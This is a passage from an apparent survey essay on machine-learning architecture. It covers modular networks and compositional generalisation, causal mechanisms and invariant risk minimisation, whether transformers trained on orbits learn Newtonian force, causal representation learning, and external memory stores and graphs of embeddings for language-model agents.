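Three other measures concern *specialisation*. *Alignment* is the distance between the network's use of its modules and the nearest arrangement with one module per rule. *Inverse mutual information* measures how little the choice of module reveals about the rule. It is 0 when the module identifies the rule exactly and 1 when it reveals nothing. In the four-module example it is 0.25, because the module reveals 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule. *Adaptation* tests whether the use of the modules changes with the frequencies of the rules.

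A network needs to do well on measures of both collapse and specialisation. If it activated its modules at random, it would use them all equally and show no collapse, but none would specialise. Balancing the load in a mixture-of-experts layer therefore prevents collapse but does not ensure specialisation.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. GT-Modular usually performed best and learned faster, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks generally beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did as well or better.

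The learned modules specialised poorly and often collapsed, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Restricting the router to the rule label helped only slightly. Every model received the rule label, and a large enough version of any of the others can represent whatever GT-Modular computes, so the gap between them and GT-Modular arose because training did not find a better solution that was available.

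Mittal and colleagues suggest that load balancing or different optimisation might narrow this gap. They did not tune the training settings for each model, and they tested only soft routing. Their study also provides little evidence about new combinations, because its out-of-distribution tests used only more widely spread numbers or different sequence lengths, and results on these tests often closely followed in-distribution performance. In an open domain, a designer would also not know how many modules to provide.

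### Identifying modules from data

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues studied when training can recover the true modules in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (2023). They generated tasks with a *teacher* network whose modules they controlled, and trained a *student* on the teacher's outputs. The student was a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network. They proved that, with unlimited data, a hypernetwork can identify the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation without learning an exponential number of combinations.

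"Up to a linear transformation" means the student may learn mixtures of the true modules. If the true modules are weight matrices A and B, it might learn A + B and A − B. Half the sum of these is A and half their difference is B, so the student can still build every combination of A and B. The student would seem poorly specialised when measured by alignment, although it could recombine its parts perfectly. Modules can therefore be useful even when they don't each correspond to a part the designer would recognise.

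In experiments with finite data, Schug and colleagues found that modular architectures generalised to new combinations and monolithic ones did not. Redhardt and colleagues later found that ordinary networks could generalise on similar tasks when trained on enough combinations, so modules are not strictly necessary for this generalisation. Hypernetworks are also modular in a loose sense. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) notes that their modules share parameters, which violates a strict definition requiring modules to be autonomous.

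Modules can reduce the number of examples a network needs. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) analyses networks in which each module receives a low-dimensional projection of the input and the network adds up the modules' outputs. Its theory assumes that the target function has the same modular structure. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, report that when the network's structure matches the target function's, a constant number of examples can be enough on controlled benchmarks, even with high-dimensional inputs.

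### Generalising to unseen quadrants

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested what happens when the designer builds in the right structure. Their networks had to learn a bell-shaped surface over two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)).

The training points all lay in the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test points came from the other two. The training data therefore included positive and negative values of each input, but never a positive value of one with a negative value of the other.

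One network processed x₁ and x₂ in separate modules before combining the results, another was fully connected, and a third resembled the modular network except that its first hidden layer mixed the two inputs. All three fitted the training quadrants, but only the modular network was about as accurate in the unseen quadrants. Its modules had learned to compute x₁² and x₂², up to a scale factor and an additive constant. It also generalised much better than the others on functions built from random waves, where the training and test regions were scattered patches.

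Two to three of every 20 modular networks found a different solution that fitted the training data but was badly wrong in the unseen quadrants. The study's averages across different training regions exclude these failures, because it dropped the five highest and five lowest errors from each set of 20.

A simplified version of the faulty solution shows why it can fit the training data. Suppose each module outputs x² for a positive input and −x² for a negative one, and the later layers ignore the sign of the sum. When both inputs have the same sign, the result is correct. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the two outputs cancel and the network predicts 1 instead of about 0.37. The training set does not determine how its two blocks relate, which is also the weakness of a training set in which half the colours appear only with half the shapes. The modular architecture made the right solution much more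 likely but did not guarantee it.

Qian and colleagues also tried to make modules form by themselves. They trained fully connected networks on a task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. With ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them in later ones. Adding noise that grew with each unit's activity led the networks to develop four separate pathways, but adding noise of a constant size did not.

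Activity-dependent noise makes mixing harmful to accuracy because each output then depends on irrelevant signals that should cancel, and noise disturbs the cancellation. Qian and colleagues also produced modularity without noise by penalising the product of a unit's squared activity and its squared outgoing weights. Networks trained with this penalty coped better with noise later, provided they had enough training data to become modular.

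But the amount of data needed to discover the modules grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on some input, the network needs training points close enough together to show that changing that input makes no difference. If one input requires m points, D inputs require roughly D·mᴰ. With m = 10, this is 40,000 points for four inputs and 800 million for eight. A learner given the structure in advance could need as few as m points.

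Modularity is much more attractive when the designer already knows the right division into modules. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution may have done the work of finding this division for the brain, so that each animal starts life with useful modules.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Standard training may actively work against modularity. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that standard training tends to produce *fractured, entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network implements one concept several times in unconnected places. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind them.

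Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and structure of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

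Each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, whereas in the trained network symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Some individual weights in the bred network could be adjusted to open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, but adjusting any weight in the trained network only distorted the image. Results were similar for two other Picbreeder images.

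Kumar and colleagues changed the weights of both networks in random directions, and only the bred network still produced meaningful variations. This test does not depend on what individual units represent, so the result counts against the possibility that the trained network represents the same features but spreads each one over many units.

The two networks give the same output for every pixel, so neither is more accurate. Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference between them matters for later learning, because small changes to the bred network produce other plausible skulls. This is indirect evidence about how easily each network would learn a new task. The comparison also favours the bred network, because people had selected its ancestors for how their images looked. Symmetry emerged in those ancestors long before the skull did, and later versions inherited it.

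The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues interpret such failures as signs that a model uses separate procedures for the same operation. But a model could also have one procedure and fail to apply it in an unusual context. A few trials on models that have since been replaced are not enough to show which explanation is right.

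Studies of how models work internally provide more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board with many narrow rules, where a person would use one rule for the whole board. One of these rules applied only after a move to a particular square when two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

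Kumar and colleagues allow that more data might unify these fragments, but they expect fractures to persist where examples are scarce, as at the frontiers of knowledge. Redhardt and colleagues' results support the more optimistic view, since the networks that generalised had also separated the tasks into parts. However, their training covered the combinations of parts well, and Kumar and colleagues expect such coverage to be missing at the frontiers.

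The separate experts in a mixture-of-experts model may interfere less with each other, but Kumar and colleagues point out that several of them may each have to learn the same principle. If four experts process computer code, for example, the model may learn the same programming rule four times.

### When modules do not match the task

The main objection to modular networks is that they help only if their division into modules matches the task. The sample-complexity theory assumes a match, GT-Modular is built with one, and the network that generalised to unseen quadrants separated exactly the inputs that the target function treats separately. If the true function depends on an interaction that the modules cannot represent, the network will be wrong no matter how much data it has. For example, a restaurant model that adds up a price for each course cannot learn a special price for lamb with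 sorbet.

Designers can reduce this risk by putting fully connected layers after the modules. These layers can learn interactions if the modules pass on the necessary information, so a poorly divided network may lose only its advantage on new combinations. Qian and colleagues found that modules at least two layers deep still learned the separate functions, despite their concern that the later layers might take over this work. This held even when the later layers were deeper than the modules.

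Qian and colleagues also mention a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold that might extend modular networks to tasks with no obvious parts. The theorem states that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For example, the product of two positive numbers is the exponential of the sum of their logarithms. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable one-variable functions exist. They can be extremely irregular, so a network may not be able to learn them from a reasonable number of examples.

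Modules can also follow divisions that people already know. Belova and colleagues propose "societies" of small specialist models, with a general model that splits each request and sends the parts to specialists in, say, law and biochemistry. Developers could update one specialist without retraining the others. This avoids having to discover the modules, but the general model has to route requests correctly. In an open domain, some requests will not fit any specialist, and a router that always chooses one will make the same kind of mistake as an insect classifier that assigns every specimen to one of its 54 taxa.

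Goyal and Bengio answer the objection by arguing that the world already divides into suitable parts, because it contains stable causal mechanisms that tend to change separately. If they are right, a designer at least knows what kind of parts to look for. But results from Mittal and Qian and their colleagues suggest that ordinary training alone will often fail to find them.

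## Causal mechanisms as units of knowledge

A *causal mechanism* is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. Goyal and Bengio use two equations to explain why they would build models out of such mechanisms. They expect E = mc² to relate mass and energy in the same way whatever else in the world changes. By contrast, the equation

GDP this year = 1.05 × GDP last year + noise

may fit a country during one period of growth, but it stops fitting when conditions there change. On held-out data from that period, it could still look perfect.

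The causal proposal is to let the distribution change, but to assume that most of the mechanisms behind it stay the same and only a few change at once.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* contains one assignment for each variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, also called its parents, and fᵢ is the mechanism. Uᵢ is random noise that represents everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of each other, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly.

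*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses the example of weather stations, each with an altitude A in kilometres and an average annual temperature T in degrees Celsius. A simple model might be A := U₁ and T := 12 − 6.5·A + U₂, in which a station at 2 km averages about −1°C.

An *intervention* replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A *hard* intervention sets a variable to a constant. Heating the air around a thermometer to 20°C replaces the second assignment with T := 20 without moving the station. Moving the station up by a kilometre changes A, and the expected temperature falls by 6.5°C. A *soft* intervention changes the function or the noise, as when a warmer climate raises the 12 in the second assignment to 14.

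A purely statistical model can predict altitude from temperature or temperature from altitude, but it does not specify what would happen if someone intervened on either. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a factor such as economic development might affect both. All three explanations can produce the same data on storks and births, so it is impossible to tell from those data which is correct without further assumptions. A causal model contains more information than a statistical one because it specifies a distribution for every possible intervention.

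### Independent mechanisms and sparse shift

Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the *causal factorisation* of the joint distribution,

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π p(Xᵢ | PAᵢ).

The principle of *independent causal mechanisms* is that changing one of these factors does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Building more stations in the mountains does not change how temperature depends on altitude, and a list of altitudes gives no information about that dependence. The variables can still be strongly correlated.

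From this principle, Schölkopf and colleagues derive the hypothesis of *sparse mechanism shift*, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of its causal factors. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, p(A), but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, p(T|A), should be nearly the same in both. In the reverse factorisation, p(T)p(A|T), both factors can differ. For example, a temperature of 5°C suggests a higher altitude in a country with more high stations.

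The causal direction also helps predict the kind of shift. A change in the distribution of the cause is a covariate shift if the input causes the label, and a label shift if the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

Both principles can fail. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that no agents are involved in producing the data. Spammers rewrite their messages when the filter changes, so the mechanism that produces spam depends on the mechanism that blocks it. Shifts also need not be sparse. When a diagnostic model is used in another country, the patients, scanners and medical practices may all differ at once.

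### What a model has to relearn

Suppose rain makes people open umbrellas, and the weather turns wetter while people's habits stay the same. A model can store the joint distribution in causal order or in reverse:

| Factorisation | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Rain | 20% | 60% |
| Causal | Umbrella, given rain | 90% | 90% |
| Causal | Umbrella, given no rain | 10% | 10% |
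| Reverse | Umbrella | 26% | 58% |
| Reverse | Rain, given an umbrella | 69% | 93% |
| Reverse | Rain, given no umbrella | 3% | 14% |

Suppose A causes B and only p(A) changes. If each variable takes two values, the causal model, p(A)p(B|A), has to change one number, and the reverse model, p(B)p(A|B), has to change all three. The gap widens with the number of values. If each variable takes ten, p(A) has 9 free numbers, because the ten probabilities must sum to 1, and the table for p(B|A) has ten rows of 9, or 90. The causal model must then relearn 9 numbers, and the reverse model up to all 99.

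Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested this case in simulation. They trained both factorisations on a large amount of data from one distribution, after which the two were equally accurate. They then changed p(A) and let both adapt to new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster, and its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the reverse model became just as accurate.

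Bengio and colleagues then used the speed of adaptation to infer the direction. Let s be the learner's current belief that A causes B. Let L(A→B) be the probability that the first model gives to the new examples as it adapts to them, and L(B→A) the same for the second. The learner adjusts s to reduce

R = −log[ s·L(A→B) + (1 − s)·L(B→A) ].

If s is 0.5 and the new examples are three times as probable under the first model, reducing R raises s. Evidence accumulates as this is repeated over many changes of distribution. Bengio and colleagues report that the method can determine the causal direction between two variables even when the learner doesn't know which intervention took place.

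This example uses the most favourable case, a change in the cause alone. If p(B|A) changes instead, the causal model must relearn 90 numbers, which is hardly better than 99. The method would infer the wrong causal direction if p(B) changed while p(A|B) stayed the same. When A causes B, that would usually require p(A) and p(B|A) to change together in precisely matched ways, which is very unlikely under the principle of independent mechanisms.

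### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a method for finding stable relations without first writing down a causal graph. It uses training data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, and aims to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, in the hope that this relation will also hold in a new one.

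The model has two parts. Φ turns an input into features, and w turns features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, the objective is to minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible choice for Φ in every environment separately.

This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty equal to the squared slope of the loss with respect to w at that point. The penalty is positive whenever rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in some environment.

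Suppose a model classifies coloured digits into two equally common groups. Shape indicates the right group 75% of the time everywhere, while colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% after deployment. Ordinary training produces a model that relies mainly on colour. But a model that uses only colour should be 90% confident in the first training environment and 80% in the second, so no single w is best in both. A model that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both, so the same w is best in both and the condition holds.

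The method needs enough environments to expose every shortcut. Suppose the background is another unreliable cue, right 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, and the two cues err independently for each label. A model could count how many of the two cues favour each group. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 0.72 to 0.02, or 36 to 1, in both environments. When they disagree, the count favours neither group. This count satisfies the condition exactly and gives 85% accuracy in training, ten points more than shape. If both cues are right only 10% of the time in use, accuracy drops to 10%. A third training environment where both cues are right 70% of the time would expose the problem, because the odds when they agree would be only about 5 to 1.

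Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear model, IRM can select a predictor that relies on shortcuts unless there are more environments than shortcut features. In the nonlinear case, a model can come very close to satisfying IRM's condition and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on test data that differ enough from the training data, which is the situation Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to handle.

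Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and small samples make them worse.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, also proved hard to beat on more realistic data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three ways of choosing the final model. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation matched or beat the best published results across the datasets. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models, since a developer has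 no labelled data from the new environment. The results show that the specialised methods had not turned stable mechanisms into a reliable advantage, not that such mechanisms are useless. Koh and colleagues also found that existing methods did not close the gap in accuracy on WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts.

Later work has improved results on constructed tasks. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares IRMv1 with a related method, MRI-v1, on two versions of the coloured digits. On one version, ordinary training gave a loss of 0.13 on the training data and 0.73 on the test data. The better of two implementations of IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.47, and MRI-v1 reached 0.29, close to the 0.24 of an ideal reference model. The other implementation of IRMv1 satisfied the invariance condition by ignoring the input, and its loss was 0.69 throughout, the same as giving each label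 a probability of one half.

### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

IRM tries to reach robustness by searching for stable relations. Richens and Everitt start from the other end and ask what an agent must have learned if it is already robust. Their theorem has five premises:

1. A finite set of variables, each with finitely many values, describes the environment and includes all common causes. The agent need not observe every variable.
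2. The agent makes a decision, and a known utility function scores it according to the state of the environment.
3. The decision does not change the environment. Classifying an image meets this condition, while driving a car does not.
4. The best decision depends on how probable the different states are.
5. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and decides optimally after any *local intervention*, or any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value.

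The conclusion is that, for almost all such environments, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are environments with exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but never their average utility.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose treating a sick patient gains 3 points, treating a healthy one loses 1, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent should treat whenever the chance of sickness is above 25%. To learn how often exposure to a virus causes sickness, an observer proposes a mixture in which a share q of patients are exposed and all the others are made healthy. If the agent starts treating at q = 50%, the chance of sickness in that mixture must be 25%, so exposure makes half of people sick. The observer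 can work out the other parts of the model by asking similar questions, each with its own mixture.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. When an agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the graph may omit weak causal links. They prove the converse too, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these interventions.

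The result applies to any architecture or training method, but "learned a causal model" here means only that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model. A table listing the best decision for every intervention would qualify, although nothing in it resembles a mechanism.

The fifth premise also requires far more than any real agent can do. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new drug needs to know how the drug affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms, but she doesn't need to cope with every conceivable change to every variable in the body. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than a full model. An agent without a causal model must fail under some intervention covered by the premise, but it may never encounter one that makes it fail.

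The theorem implies that a transfer learning algorithm can adapt to every such shift only if its training data contain enough information to identify the causal structure. Labelled examples from one source usually don't, because the same joint distribution fits both causal directions. Unlabelled inputs from new environments can help in principle, because if an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the inputs, the label must be a cause of the inputs.

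*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this reasoning from agents that are robust to changes in their environment to agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without learning how its actions change the state of the environment.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can predict accurately on its training distribution and still meet none of these demands for robustness. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) points out that two different force laws can produce exactly the same circular motion. A recording of that motion therefore cannot show which law produced it. For example, gravity weakens with the square of distance, while the pull of a spring grows with distance. If both have strength 1 at distance 1, they can hold a body on the same circle of radius 1 at the same speed. But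 at distance 2, gravity has a strength of 0.25 and the spring has a strength of 2.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on much more varied orbits had learned Newton's laws. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

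Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model generalised from a few examples of a new task. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's *state* consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each labelled with a different simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. A model that had learned to represent orbits by their state should give similar answers for similar states. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

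In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true state.

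One objection is that a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the mass needed to calculate the force cannot be inferred from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance varies, so a model that had learned the inverse-square law could calculate the remaining forces from one of these values. They also found a similar failure for pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion.

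A smaller test used three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about language models today.

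Pretraining can teach a model something useful even if the model generalises poorly from a few examples. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on the board game Othello. One model first learned to predict moves and was then trained to judge which colour had more pieces. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that started from random weights. When other pretrained models had to reconstruct whole boards, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They had kept the information needed to predict moves but lost some other details of the board.

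In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a cloud in its internal map. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up.

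What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. With 100 positions, a linear decoder could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for force was only about 0.9. With two positions, the decoder recovered the force better than the ellipse's shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for force. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

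The restriction to two positions almost forces this result. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the force, to predict well. But the designers knew in advance that two positions were enough, which is a substantial piece of physics. Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet per system and a sun of fixed mass. The Keplerian models predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, so a developer who selected models by test error would have rejected the Newtonian ones. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would do better in situations unlike the training data.

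*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a model can corrupt the physics it has already learned. If so, fine-tuning tests like those of Vafa and colleagues could underestimate what a model has learned. Decoding the force from activations could overestimate it, because this does not show that the model uses the force to make its predictions.

The orbit results are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem. The transformer was never trained to predict what would happen if someone changed the law of gravity or pushed a planet off course, so training did little to make it separate the force from the shape of the orbit.

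### Finding the variables

Every causal model described so far starts with named variables, such as altitude, rain or mass. A camera supplies only pixels. *Causal representation learning* tries to find the causal variables in raw data, along with the relations between them. Suppose the observed data are

x = g(z),

where z contains the hidden causal variables and g, the *mixing function*, turns them into pixels or other measurements. As *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) explains, methods in this field aim to recover both g and the causal graph that connects the variables in z.

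In general, the data do not determine z. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables,

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model built on u fits the data exactly as well as one built on z, however much data there is.

A sparse shift can distinguish z from u. If an intervention raises the mean of z₁ by 2, only one variable changes in a model in terms of z, while both shift by about 1.4 in a model in terms of u. A learner that assumes sparse shifts will therefore choose z. But if there were a third variable and only z₁ changed, the learner could still fail to separate the other two.

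Theorems that guarantee recovery therefore combine several kinds of condition. They restrict the mixing function g, for example to linear functions, or make assumptions about the noise, such as independence. Many also require data from enough different interventions to distinguish each hidden variable from the rest. Even then, they typically leave the order and scale of the variables undetermined. Independence of the hidden variables is enough on its own when g is linear and at most one of them is Gaussian, but not when g can be any nonlinear function. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* addresses the easier problem of finding which hidden mechanisms have changed without recovering the whole graph.

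Finding the variables seems to be the harder part, since Schott and colleagues' small network generalised almost perfectly when given the true factors of a picture.

There is also no single correct set of variables. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the right level of detail depends on the tasks and on which interventions are possible. A robot that carries cups can treat a cup as one object, but one that repairs cups needs a separate variable for the handle.

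In an open domain, the list of variables may have to grow. Richens and Everitt note that adding variables to an environment is not naturally an intervention, so their theorem does not cover it. For example, today's causal graph of lung illness has no variable for a disease that does not exist yet. If such a disease appeared, some of the graph's mechanisms, such as the effect of inflamed lungs on breathing, would probably still hold for patients who had it. But a model could use those mechanisms only after someone, or the model itself, had added the disease to the graph.

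## Knowledge held outside the weights in stores, graphs and programs

An *external store* is a body of knowledge outside the weights that a model can search, read and sometimes write to. It can contain text, graphs or programs, and developers can add to it without retraining the model. For example, adding a new disease to a causal graph is easy if the graph is stored in a file, but hard if it exists only as a pattern spread over billions of weights. The model still has to find the right entry and use it correctly.

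### Finding and reading a passage

The most common way to use a store is *retrieval-augmented generation*, which relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a word, sentence or picture, and items with similar meanings get similar lists. To build the store, developers cut documents into passages and save each passage with its embedding. When a question arrives, the same network computes the question's embedding, and a database returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

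A common measure of closeness is the *cosine similarity* of two embeddings u and v,

(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0. Real embeddings can have thousands of dimensions. *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), an essay by Eric Drexler, a technologist best known for his early work on nanotechnology, points out that the similarity of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so even 0.05 is unlikely to arise by chance. In a store of a billion random vectors, however, about 700,000 would exceed 0.05 by chance. It is therefore safer to take the few closest passages than everything above a fixed threshold.

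The retrieved passages then go into the model's input along with the question. In each attention layer of a transformer, every token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The layer's output for a token is

y = Σ exp(wᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(wᵢ), with wᵢ = q · kᵢ / √D,

where the sums run over that token and all earlier ones, and D is the number of dimensions. If only two tokens are available and their scores are 2 and 0, their values get weights of 88% and 12%. This lets facts from the passage influence the answer while the model's weights stay the same. It is in-context learning in which a search engine selects the context.

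A store can also reduce the number of parameters a model needs. *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, a 2022 post by Drexler, cites RETRO, a DeepMind system that retrieved text from a collection of trillions of tokens. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 but had 1/25 as many parameters, and each retrieval took 10 milliseconds.

### What agents write down

Language-model agents, which use tools over many steps, can write to their stores as well as read them. A coding agent, for example, may keep a text file of a project's conventions and read it at the start of each session. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a memory *explicit* if it has its own operations for reading and writing. The keys and values that a transformer keeps for earlier tokens are *implicit* memory, a by-product of its computation.

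Reading a whole file of notes takes more compute as the file grows. One alternative is a graph, which *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) defines as a changing set of nodes, links between them, and attributes such as text or embeddings. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes a system in which each node is a lesson from earlier tasks. A language model reads a short index of the lessons and picks a few as entry points. A simple program then follows the links for a limited number of steps and loads the full text of the lessons it reaches. If it starts from two lessons, follows links for two steps, and each lesson links to three others, it loads at most 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 26 lessons, however many the store contains. After the task, the model adds or revises lessons and links in a separate call. The index still grows with the store, so the total amount of text to read does too.

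Other systems differ in what they record and how they choose it. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate nodes for entities, events, episodes and facts, and reorganises the part of the graph the agent has just used. *SAGE* (2026) learns both the program that writes the graph and the program that reads it. A system in the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) links a person's face, voice and written records in one graph.

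These stores keep growing unless something removes entries. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) notes that well-known graph systems such as GraphRAG, HippoRAG and Mem0 concentrate on adding information and keeping it consistent, and largely do not address unlimited growth. Wrong entries can also go uncorrected. An agent that draws the wrong lesson from one failure may read that lesson before every later attempt and keep avoiding the action that would disprove it.

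Retrieval supplies a model with new facts, but the model must still be able to interpret them. Suppose someone describes a new species of mayfly as having seven pairs of gills and a dark band on each wing. A vision-language model may be able to identify the species from this description alone, but only if it can already recognise gills and wing bands.

The search step also depends on a network trained on older data. The name of a new disease may be missing from that data, so the network could embed a question about the disease close to unrelated passages. The model would then not receive the answer, even though the store contains it. Also searching for exact words can reduce this risk, but not when the question describes the disease without naming it.

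### Drexler's graphs of embeddings

Text is a convenient format for a store because people and language models already read it. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes a format designed for machines, called *quasilinguistic neural representations*, or QNRs. A QNR is a graph whose nodes carry embeddings in place of words and whose links take the place of syntax. *Language for Intelligent Machines* summarises Drexler's report *QNRs* (2021), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

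The sentence "The nurse gave him the wrong pills" might become a graph with one node for the event, linked to nodes for the giver, the recipient and the thing given. The recipient's node could have an embedding computed from a photograph, which captures details of his face that would take paragraphs to describe. Every other statement about him could link to the same node, so a reader would not have to work out whom "him" refers to.

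Drexler argues that QNRs can express everything natural language can, and more, because an embedding can stand for any word and a graph can represent any sentence's syntax. The harder part is finding representations that different systems can use, and this argument doesn't show that training will do so. Drexler suggests training systems to translate text into QNRs and back, and to fill in missing parts of a graph.

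A collection of embeddings needs links to represent how its parts are related. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words, so a store that kept only the set of word embeddings could not tell the two sentences apart. A single embedding of each whole sentence could, but Drexler argues in his post that similarity search is poorly suited to representing the connections between parts. Like the classical answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, his answer uses structured representations that share parts, but training shapes both the parts and the structures.

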